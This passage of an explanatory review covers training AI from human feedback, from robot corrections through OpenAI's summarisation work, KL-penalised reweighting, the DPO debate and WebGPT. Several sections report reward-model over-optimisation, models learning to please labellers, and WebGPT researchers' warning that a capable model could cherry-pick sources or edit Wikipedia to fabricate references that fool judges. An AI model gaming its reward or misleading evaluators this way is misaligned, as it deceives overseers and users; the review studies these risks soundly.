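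Researchers disagree about how far to trust the corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots for shops, follows π∗0.6 in always treating them as good. *ROVE* (2026) warns that people controlling humanoids are often hesitant or wrong, and uses a learned value network to extract a better policy from this mixed-quality data. In *BEE* (2026), the system learns which parts of a correction people make consistently, stays close to the human on those, and learns the rest through practice. BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of practice data. This suggests that how a system uses corrections can matter a lot, although the methods may differ in other ways.

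Robots can also improve through practice without human feedback. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), the feedback came from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen when the robot acts. Average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% after copying demonstrations to 75.1% after practice. Improvement after copying demonstrations therefore does not by itself show that human preferences helped.

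In all these systems, people could at least demonstrate the task. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three tasks at which skilled operators using a virtual-reality controller succeeded at most once in ten attempts: moving a plate of loose tomatoes, standing a marker on its end and pouring wine. But the operators could immediately say what had gone wrong, for example that the plate had tilted too far.

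The researchers had an AI coding agent write software limits, called guardrails, that block or adjust risky commands. After each round of attempts, the agent revised the guardrails using video and recorded movements. In one round of the marker task, operators got the marker upright in nine out of ten attempts, then knocked it over as they let go. The agent added a rule that holds the hand still while the fingers open, then lets it move only straight up. With the final guardrails, operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts, and policies that copied the resulting data succeeded in 60% to 70%.

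The robots therefore did far better than people working without help, but not better than the assisted demonstrations they learned from. Little of the improvement came from human judgement. Operators could record whether an attempt had worked and add comments, but the coding agent did not need their explanations.

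## Summaries preferred to those people wrote

Two years after the backflip experiment, OpenAI finished its first project on teaching language models with comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarise text, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones up to 96% of the time. By that measure the model far exceeded the demonstrations, but it had mostly learned to copy sentences from the text it was summarising.

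The model started as GPT-2, a network with 774 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in web pages. Because of this training, even the model's first attempts were readable English that people could judge, which avoided a problem in earlier work with robots and Atari games. On two simple tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a happy tone or with vivid description, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88% and 86% of the time.

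Training models to write summaries took more work, with the largest runs using 60,000 choices by paid labellers. While the model was training, labellers repeatedly picked the best of four machine-written summaries. The texts were news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and posts from Reddit, whose users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The main model never trained on the human-written summaries, which were used only for comparison. The table shows how often labellers preferred the first item in each pair.

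| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-trained model against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Feedback-trained model against a model that imitates those summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Feedback-trained model against the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences against human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source text, which take no skill to copy, to both the model's summaries and the human-written ones. The model also copied whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, although it usually skipped greetings such as "hi" at the start of a post.

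Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers had told labellers to penalise mistakes and repetition, but not copying. They then checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves. For the feedback-trained model, 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained to imitate people. The imitation model paraphrased, but often swapped names or ran separate sentences together.

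Labellers preferred copied text to summaries by people for reasons beyond accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, because it is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate. On the Reddit task, the researchers agreed with one another on which summary to choose about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They also warned that it is "perilous" to have the people who trained a model evaluate it, since it may only have learned to please them.

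The labels had arrived continuously during training, as in the 2017 experiments, which made quality control harder. The reward model might already have learned from a careless labeller's answers by the time anyone noticed the problem. The researchers decided to collect labels for the next project in large batches.

### Training the labellers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models and put much more effort into the labelling. They objected to plain imitation partly because a model that learns to predict human-written text gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than choosing a different synonym. It also has to give some probability to bad summaries, because people write those too.

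"Learning to summarize from human feedback" started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169 whose writers had added summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The demonstrations came from ordinary people summarising their own posts. They knew the facts better than anyone, but they weren't professional writers, and nobody had checked their work.

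OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to judge the summaries and paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. New labellers practised on pairs that the researchers had already judged, and for some pairs they immediately saw the researchers' choice and the reasons for it. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposes ambiguities that someone who has just read the post might miss. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers discussed disagreements with some labellers by video call.

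On the comparisons that the researchers had judged most often, the contract labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labellers had therefore learned the researchers' standard about as well as anyone could. Although they could not have programmed a reward for a good summary, they were no longer non-experts at judging summaries after this training.

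The reward model began as a copy of a language model trained to imitate the Reddit summaries. The researchers replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score for a post and its summary, then trained the model on 64,832 comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

To test what the reward models had learned, the researchers swapped the roles of people in summaries so that, for example, the wrong person had done the cheating. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

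Finally, the policy, which had also started by imitating the Reddit summaries, practised by writing a million summaries and received one score for each.

### Better than the posters

The researchers measured success by how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. A model with 12 billion parameters, trained only to imitate the posters, won 43% of the time. A model about a tenth of that size, trained on human feedback, won 61% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion parameters, also trained on feedback, won about 70%.

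The imitator ran at a temperature of 0, much like the chess networks that outplayed their sources, but people still preferred the posters' summaries slightly more often than the imitator's. Most posters may have shared the same bad habits, such as leaving out much of the story.

Some of the feedback-trained models' advantage came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the labellers' choices from which model or person had written each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. They estimated that with summaries of equal length, the larger model's win rate would fall from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over an imitator of the same size.

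Labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger feedback-trained model's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of the imitator's. The biggest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included.

These results show that the model beat the typical demonstration, but not the best. Each of its summaries was compared with one person's summary of the same post, and many of those were poor. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), an online discussion of the work, Rohin Shah pointed out that beating summaries of such uneven quality doesn't make a model superhuman. OpenAI agreed, writing that its models had "likely not reached human-level performance".

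News articles show how weak a human-written baseline can be. On the 7-point scale, labellers gave an average of 5.54 to news sites' own highlights and 6.23 to the first three sentences of the article. This looked like a repeat of the 2019 problem, so the researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labellers had preferred the opening sentences by at least 3 points. They found the labellers' explanations sensible. In 13 cases, the highlights left out a key point, often because the editor had assumed that readers would see the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that wasn't in the article.

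Another commenter in the same discussion, nostalgebraist, objected that the same labellers seemed to have both trained and judged the final models. In the final evaluation, labellers matched the researchers' judgement 73% of the time, as often as they matched each other, which partly answers the objection. But the researchers had taught the labellers what to look for, so the two groups' judgements weren't independent, and a specialist editor might have ranked the summaries differently.

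A bigger gap in the evidence is that the experiment didn't include a model trained on good demonstrations. The labellers spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries. They could have spent that time writing careful summaries for a model to imitate, but the researchers considered this too expensive to test. The experiment therefore shows that expensive comparisons improved on free demonstrations from Reddit, but not that an hour of comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour of writing them.

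### The limits of optimisation

The researchers also tested how far they could train a policy to raise its score from a reward model. They trained several policies against an earlier reward model, letting some drift further than others from the imitator they had all started as. Labellers liked the summaries more as the drift increased at first, but with further drift the quality fell, and eventually higher predicted scores went with summaries that people liked less.

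The best policies wrote summaries with about the same predicted score as the top 1% of human-written ones. Training a policy to score even higher made its summaries worse, much as training against a frozen reward model had led to worse play in some Atari games. In one example OpenAI published, a 28-year-old had asked Reddit whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, and the over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

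To control the drift, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward. The policy then maximises:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the imitator it started as. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the imitator to gain more reward.

This problem has an exact solution. For each possible output, take the probability that the starting model gives it, multiply by exp(reward/β), and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

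new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the total. If we write out the KL divergence and combine its logarithm with the reward, the quantity to maximise becomes β ln Z − β × KL(policy, solution). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches only when the policy equals the solution, so the solution is the best policy.

Suppose the starting model can write three summaries of a post. It writes a dull one (reward 0) 70% of the time, a decent one (reward 1) 25% of the time and an excellent one (reward 3) 5% of the time. With β = 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, which add up to 2.38. Dividing each by 2.38 gives the new probabilities, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

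| Policy | Dull | Decent | Excellent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Trained with β = 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Trained with β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Trained with β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 |

With β = 1, the average reward nearly quadruples, but the policy still writes the dull summary 29% of the time. Always writing the excellent one would give a reward of 3, but the penalty of ln(1/0.05), about 3.0, would cancel almost all of it. The solution in the table has 0.87 left after its penalty.

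If the starting model copies human demonstrators, this calculation shows how RLHF can exceed them. The reward model can score a good summary highly even if only one person in twenty would write it, so the trained policy learns to write such summaries more often and beats the average demonstration. Lowering the copy's temperature to 0 would instead produce the dull summary every time and earn a reward of 0, which is worse than the copy before RLHF.

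The policy might also beat the best demonstration. A language model can combine phrases and facts in ways that nobody in its training data did, and if one of these combinations scores highly, training will make it more common. But the starting model has to be able to produce it. Suppose a fourth summary, better than all the others, has a reward of 10 and a starting probability of zero. Its new probability is zero times exp(10), which is zero.

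In practice, a language model gives every string of words at least a tiny probability, but training still has to find the good ones. There are far too many possible summaries to calculate Z, and the policy can learn only from those it writes. A summary that the starting model would write once in a billion attempts is unlikely to turn up in a million, unless training first makes similar summaries more common. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ideal policy in one artificial test, and found that their trained policy still fell well short of it after 2 million attempts. More training closed most of the gap.

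The formula also applies to a mistaken reward. If the "excellent" summary is actually gibberish that the reward model scores too highly, the policy will write gibberish 42% of the time instead of 5%. The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses RLHF as this kind of reweighting and finds that it helps when the reward matches what people want, but can amplify the error when it doesn't. Reweighting also has a drawback when people want different things, because a policy that concentrates on one idea of a good summary is less useful to someone who wanted another.

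### Why not learn directly from the comparisons?

The solution can also be turned around. If training reweights outputs according to their rewards, the change in an output's probability reveals its reward:

reward = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + β ln Z

In the example with β = 1, the logarithms for the three summaries are −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13. Adding ln Z, which is 0.87, recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 3. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same post, so Z cancels and nobody has to calculate it.

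Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to create *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO treats the policy as its own reward model, instead of training a separate one, and adjusts the policy's probabilities until they predict people's choices. The policy doesn't have to generate text during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes DPO as much simpler to implement than the two-stage method.

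The two-stage method usually works better than DPO, even though it seems DPO should work at least as well. A reward model learns only from the comparisons, so using one can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. Letting the policy write new summaries doesn't add any either, if only the reward model judges them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the two-stage method's advantage in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

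They first proved that the two methods give the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions. They then tried to reproduce those conditions on the Reddit summaries. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and learned from the same comparisons, and both methods used DPO to adjust the policy. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy was trained with DPO on the top and bottom summaries as a new pair.

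With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version's summaries still won more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only some of them. A round of two-stage training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human feedback.

The team examined several possible explanations, but none solved the puzzle. One was that the extra machine-labelled summaries made it easier for the computer to find a good policy, even though they contained no new information. More of them should then have helped further, but nearly tripling the training data barely changed the result. Another was that reward models benefit more from varied data, yet the second round of training still helped when all the comparisons came from a single policy. Reward models did cope better with unfamiliar summaries, but they were also better at predicting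 choices between familiar kinds of summary.

The remaining explanation was the *generation-verification gap*, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. People have this gap, which is why someone who can't do a backflip can teach a robot to do one. Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks also have it when they learn from data.

They give the example of a maze. A reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, and a few examples may be enough to show this. A policy has to specify which way to turn at every point, so learning one takes examples from the whole maze. If the reward is simpler to learn than the policy, a limited set of comparisons will teach it more accurately. Reinforcement learning can then work out the turns without further human feedback. In effect, the two-stage method searches only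 the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search all policies.

This is a version of the classical argument for inverse reinforcement learning over behavioural cloning. It depends on neural networks needing less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to learn both. Many experiments suggest that they do, but researchers disagree about why.

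### Removing the gap

If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first made summaries easier to produce by limiting them to two words. With so few steps to plan, a policy is hardly more complicated than the reward. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons because no human ones existed. The two-stage method improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

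The second was to make judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, an automatic score that roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary also appear, in the same order, in the machine's summary. A reward model could predict this score exactly only if it had learned the human-written summary for every post, and a policy that had learned those summaries could copy them out. Here the two-stage method gave no improvement, although there was room for some, since another round of plain DPO raised the policy's score slightly.

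The results match the explanation's prediction, and few of the rival explanations yield any prediction about them. But the tests changed other things besides the gap. Two-word summaries also leave less room for one policy to outperform another, and a reward model that can't learn to predict ROUGE-L well would give poor guidance whatever the cause. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

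They did have separate evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. They used reward models of different sizes to choose the best of several summaries, and a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy. One larger than the policy didn't noticeably help.

### Replies and later tests

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy trained with DPO can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. So having to learn both doesn't explain why a policy is a worse judge than a separate reward model. A policy judges by how much training has changed an answer's probability. Training can double the probability of every correct answer relative to the wrong ones, and the policy will still almost never produce a correct one if those answers were extremely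 rare to begin with.

They demonstrated this with a puzzle: finding a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be extremely hard. After training, the policy couldn't produce a single correct route, though it told correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for a separate reward model.

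Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's reliance on exact wording. When DPO makes one answer more likely, it may not raise the probability of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. A separate reward model scores the network's internal summary of the whole answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. In tests on six language models, separate reward models did better than DPO-trained policies when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. The policies did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or programming.

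This weakens one part of the argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because the poorer judgement of DPO-trained policies may be unrelated to the difficulty of producing answers. It doesn't refute the whole argument, since a policy that recognises correct routes but can't produce any is still useless as a policy.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, found that either method can perform better. With unlimited data, the two-stage method does at least as well if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well. When both are adequate, the methods perform equally well. In a small experiment, the researchers limited each network in turn by freezing some of its layers, and the results matched these predictions.

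They proved that, with limited data, the two-stage method can have an advantage even when both networks are adequate. In their example, a reward could depend on any of *d* features of an answer but depends on only *k* of them. The reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k ln(d)/n, where *n* is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000. DPO doesn't benefit from the reward's simplicity because a policy has to choose each word according to everything that might follow it, which mixes the reward with the starting model's probabilities. This supports Swamy and colleagues' idea that simple rewards are easier to learn than the policies they lead to.

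The proof covers only two-token answers, and a computationally efficient version of the method has a weaker guarantee. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another way to train a policy from a reward model, cites the result as motivation but cautions that the result doesn't show that reward models always perform better.

A rival theory emphasises fresh feedback. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a form of DPO in which someone judges new answers from the latest policy after each round. As the policy improves, it produces more good answers, so the next comparisons are more informative. A learner that uses only the starting model's answers needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² to reduce the error to ε. With fresh comparisons, the number is proportional to ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.01,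 these factors are 10,000 and 4.6.

This may explain much of the benefit of continuing feedback, as in the 2017 experiments. But it can't fully explain the results on Reddit summaries. Kim and colleagues assume that each new label reflects the true preferences, while the new labels for the summaries came from a reward model that had learned only from the old comparisons.

The generation-verification gap doesn't always appear. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no gap on a set of factual questions, and another in which models were better at producing answers than checking them on some tasks. Its own experiments with invented facts found a consistent gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. If Swamy and colleagues are right, then outside that range a reward model should offer little advantage over direct training.

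## WebGPT: a direct comparison with the people who gave the demonstrations

The Reddit summaries were a weak standard because nobody had asked the posters to write what the labellers wanted. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran a fairer test in *WebGPT*. They paid people to demonstrate a task, trained a language model on the demonstrations and on comparisons, and then compared the model's answers with new ones from the same kind of demonstrators. Judges preferred the model's answers 56% of the time.

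Nakano and colleagues aimed for WebGPT to outperform people. They collected comparisons because training on demonstrations alone "is unlikely to lead far beyond human performance".

### Answering questions with a browser

The questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In one example from Nakano and colleagues, someone asks how to train the local crows to bring gifts. The model had to research each question on the web and write a short answer with references.

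The model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which has up to 175 billion parameters and handles only text, so the researchers built a text-only browser. At each step, the model receives a summary of the question, the passages it has quoted so far, its past actions and part of the current page. It then issues a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The summary is its only memory of earlier steps. After at most 100 actions, it writes an answer from the quoted passages. To stop the model from copying existing answers, the researchers had the browser remove links to Reddit and Quora and block pages that shared a ten-word sequence with the question or its Reddit answer.

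The demonstrators used a graphical version of the same browser, with almost the same information and actions. This avoided the problem with Christiano's block-stacking robot, which couldn't move the way its teacher did. The demonstrations were also necessary, because without them GPT-3 couldn't write commands in the right format and so couldn't have produced anything worth judging.

Fifty-six contractors provided 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and the five most active provided about half of the data. They were non-experts in that they couldn't program a reward or judge every subject as a specialist would, but they could do the task. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so judging wasn't much quicker than doing the task. The contractors in 2017 had compared clips of robots in a few seconds.

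### Four training methods

Nakano and colleagues used the data in four ways:

1. **Behavioural cloning.** GPT-3 learned to predict the demonstrators' commands and answers.
2. **Reward modelling.** A copy of the cloned model learned from about 16,000 comparisons to score an answer and its references. The researchers kept the other comparisons for evaluation.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The cloned model practised answering questions to raise its score from the reward model, with the same kind of penalty for drift as in the summary experiments.
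4. **Best-of-n sampling.** The cloned model answered each question n times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score. This needs no further training, but it takes n times as much computing to answer a question.

The best system used the largest model and n = 64. The table shows how often judges preferred the first item in each pair, with a tie counting as half.

| Comparison | First item preferred |
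|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against demonstrators' answers | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the cloned model | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against the cloned model | 58% |
| Best-of-64, without its references, against the top Reddit answers | 69% |

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone.

### How far is 56% from 50%?

The paper shows standard errors as bars on its charts but doesn't give the number of comparisons, which can be estimated from two later papers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues obtained the evaluation data from the WebGPT team. It included 637 overall judgements comparing a demonstrator's answer with an answer from one of three versions of WebGPT, or about 212 per version if they divide evenly. *WebGLM* (2023), which describes a rival system, used the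 272 questions on WebGPT's demonstration website, which may be the same set before ties were removed.

With 212 to 272 comparisons, the standard error is 3.0 to 3.4 percentage points. This puts the result 1.8 to 2 standard errors above 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 62%. Counting ties as half a win would make the standard error slightly smaller. But if a few contractors did most of the judging, their personal tastes could have shifted the result by more than the standard error reflects. The model was probably a little better than the demonstrators by the judges' standard, but a larger test could have found no difference.

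The 68% is much more clearly above 50%. Even with only 100 comparisons, the gap would be more than three standard errors. The 58% for reinforcement learning is about as uncertain as the 56%, if it comes from a similar number of comparisons.

People preferred the demonstrator's answer in 61% of the 637 judgements that Xu and colleagues obtained. If the three versions are the three model sizes in the paper, the smaller two must have lost clearly to the demonstrators for the overall figure to be this high.

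### Would a plain copy have done as well?

Nakano and colleagues concluded that human feedback was essential, because they wouldn't expect a model's answers to be preferred to the demonstrators' more than 50% of the time if it only imitated demonstrations. They allowed that this might still happen if the model was less noisy than the people it imitated. The chess networks that outplayed their sources did so this way, so a result above 50% doesn't by itself show that human feedback was responsible.

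The paper does not directly compare the cloned model with the demonstrators, but its other results allow an estimate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, best-of-64's 68% win rate against the cloned model puts its score ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75 above the cloned model's, and its 56% win rate against the demonstrators puts its score 0.24 above theirs. The cloned model is therefore 0.51 below the demonstrators, so judges would prefer its answers to the demonstrators' about 37% of the time. If each measured win rate has a standard error of 3 points, the plausible range is about 30% to 46%.

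This supports the researchers' conclusion if the formula describes these judges reasonably well. Even if the copy was less noisy than the demonstrators, that didn't let it beat them. By the same calculation, the model trained with reinforcement learning would win about 45% of the time, so it probably didn't exceed the demonstrators either, and only the combination of human feedback and 64 attempts did.

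The cloned model also relied partly on human judgement, because the researchers used human evaluations and the reward model's scores to choose its sampling temperature and how long to train it. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning, so comparing against a poorly tuned cloned model would have made the later methods look better than they were.

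A similar system that learned only by imitation also fell short of its demonstrators. *WebCPM* (2023) trained a model of 10 billion parameters to research and answer questions in Chinese. Judges preferred its answers to the human ones 19% of the time and rated them equal 13.5% of the time, a win rate of about 26% if ties count as half. The result depended heavily on which human answers were used for comparison. Against answers from an older collection, the same system won 47.5% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that their own demonstrators had written better answers.

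The contractors spent about 2,700 hours on the 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model. In that time, they could have given about 10,700 more demonstrations, which would have made the collection 2.7 times as large. Nakano and colleagues found that each doubling of the demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13, as measured by a separate reward model. If that trend continued, the extra demonstrations would have added about 0.19, and judges would have preferred the new cloned model to the old one 55% of the time.

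That is close to the 58% from reinforcement learning, given the uncertainty in both figures. So for a model that answers each question once, it's unclear whether an hour of comparing helped more than an hour of demonstrating. The clear advantage of the comparisons was that they produced a reward model, which could then choose among 64 answers. More demonstrations would have improved each answer a little but wouldn't have provided a way to pick the best one.

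### Choosing the best of 64

Suppose a model writes 65 answers to a question, and a perfect judge picks the best of the first 64. The last answer beats that pick only if it is the best of all 65. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, so this happens 1/65 of the time, and best-of-64 wins the other 64/65, or 98.5%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that n/(n + 1) is the highest win rate that best-of-n can reach against a single answer from the same model.

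WebGPT's win rate was only 68%. Some of the shortfall comes from the judges, since two contractors agreed on only 73% of comparisons. As a rough model, suppose each judge independently picks the truly better answer with probability q. Two judges then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 73% when q is about 84%. Even a perfect choice among the 64 answers would then win only about 83% of the time.

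The reward model's errors would account for the remaining drop, from 83% to 68%, and probably for more than that. Telling the best of 64 answers from an ordinary one should be easier than telling apart the two answers in a typical comparison, so judges would make fewer mistakes and a perfect choice would win more than 83% of the time.

Best-of-n changes a model's behaviour surprisingly little. Place all possible answers on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n answers falls at position u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so:

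KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.17 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a model has just two possible answers and gives each half the time, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to exact when the same answer is very unlikely to come up twice, as with paragraphs of text.

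Reinforcement learning moved the largest WebGPT model about 12 nats from the cloned model, nearly four times as far as best-of-n with 64 attempts, but improved it less. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and then evaluate what it found, while a model that answers once has to choose links without knowing which will be useful. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from cloned and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier to exploit through reinforcement learning than through best-of-n. Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning.

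The brute-force method soon needs a very large number of answers, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach a divergence of 10 nats. By the formula, 12 nats would take about 440,000. But even best-of-4 improved WebGPT significantly.

Best-of-n is hard to improve on among methods that only draw answers from a model and score them. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n's shortfall in win rate is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. A larger n doesn't always help, because best-of-n can over-optimise the reward model, a problem that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

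### Better overall, but no more accurate

The 56% is for overall usefulness. On factual accuracy, the best model was about level with the demonstrators. In the pooled data from all three versions, people preferred the demonstrators' answers 52% of the time for accuracy and 70% of the time for coherence.

The tests also show only that the model beat the average demonstration. Each one compared an answer selected from 64 model attempts with one person's single attempt. Nobody compared the model's answer with the best of several demonstrators' answers to the same question, which would have been much harder to beat.

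The judges followed the same procedure as the people whose comparisons had trained the reward model. This was fair to the demonstrators, because their instructions stressed much the same qualities, but it wasn't an independent test. The comparison with Reddit was more independent because it used new contractors with only brief instructions. But Nakano and colleagues consider it less meaningful, partly because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers.

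Xu and colleagues provide another reason to discount the win over Reddit. They hired specialists in seven fields to compare highly rated Reddit answers with answers from a version of GPT-3 that had no browser. The specialists preferred the model's answers 62% of the time. The rate ranged from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history, where the human answers were longest.

Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to elicit false answers based on common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than humans. One of its false answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true, in response to a question about whether a dream and a wish will bring success. The researchers attribute such errors to unreliable sources, which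 the model quoted more readily on questions unlike its training questions.

### Why the answers had references

A contractor who knows no biology can't easily tell whether an explanation of blood clots is correct. Independent research would be slow, and two contractors might reach different conclusions. Nakano and colleagues therefore asked the narrower question of whether each claim was *supported* by a reliable reference or by common knowledge.

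Contractors read both answers and their references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and could mark how well each claim was supported. They then gave an overall preference, in which unsupported claims mattered most. Training used only this preference. The contractors agreed with the researchers on 74% of comparisons, about as often as they agreed with one another.

But a supported claim can still be false, since sources can be wrong or out of date. Xu and colleagues compared 50 written explanations from WebGPT's judges with 50 from their own specialists. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the WebGPT judges in 20. Specialists also cited completeness as a deciding factor twice as often, while WebGPT's judges paid more attention to whether an answer was concise and specific. The two groups judged different questions and models, so the numbers aren't strictly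 comparable. Still, someone relying on a few quoted passages could plausibly miss an error or omission that those passages don't reveal.

The researchers expected references to become less useful as models improved. Training rewards a model for finding sources that convince the judge, and these may not represent the evidence fairly. OpenAI wrote that a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick such sources, and that there were already signs of this. WebGPT also usually accepted the assumptions in a question. In a small test of 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, it seemed to give inaccurate answers more often when the question took the false belief for granted, as in "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" References can make such answers worse for users by making them look authoritative.

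Nakano and colleagues suggested debate between AI systems as a remedy. They also warned that a more capable system, if it could fill in forms on websites, might fool the judges completely by editing Wikipedia to create the reference it needed. The system could learn this without a demonstration, because reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior once the system tried it by chance. Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low, since its browser could only search and follow links.

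## Chat assistants: from written examples to comparisons and automatic checks

WebGPT did only one job. A chat assistant has to answer whatever its users type, from a request for baby names to a question about a piece of code. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was an early attempt at this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the three steps they used to train it from GPT-3:

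1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to copy them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from the first step practised on further prompts to raise its score from the reward model, with the usual penalty for drift.

| Step | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Sent by customers | What people supplied |
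|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

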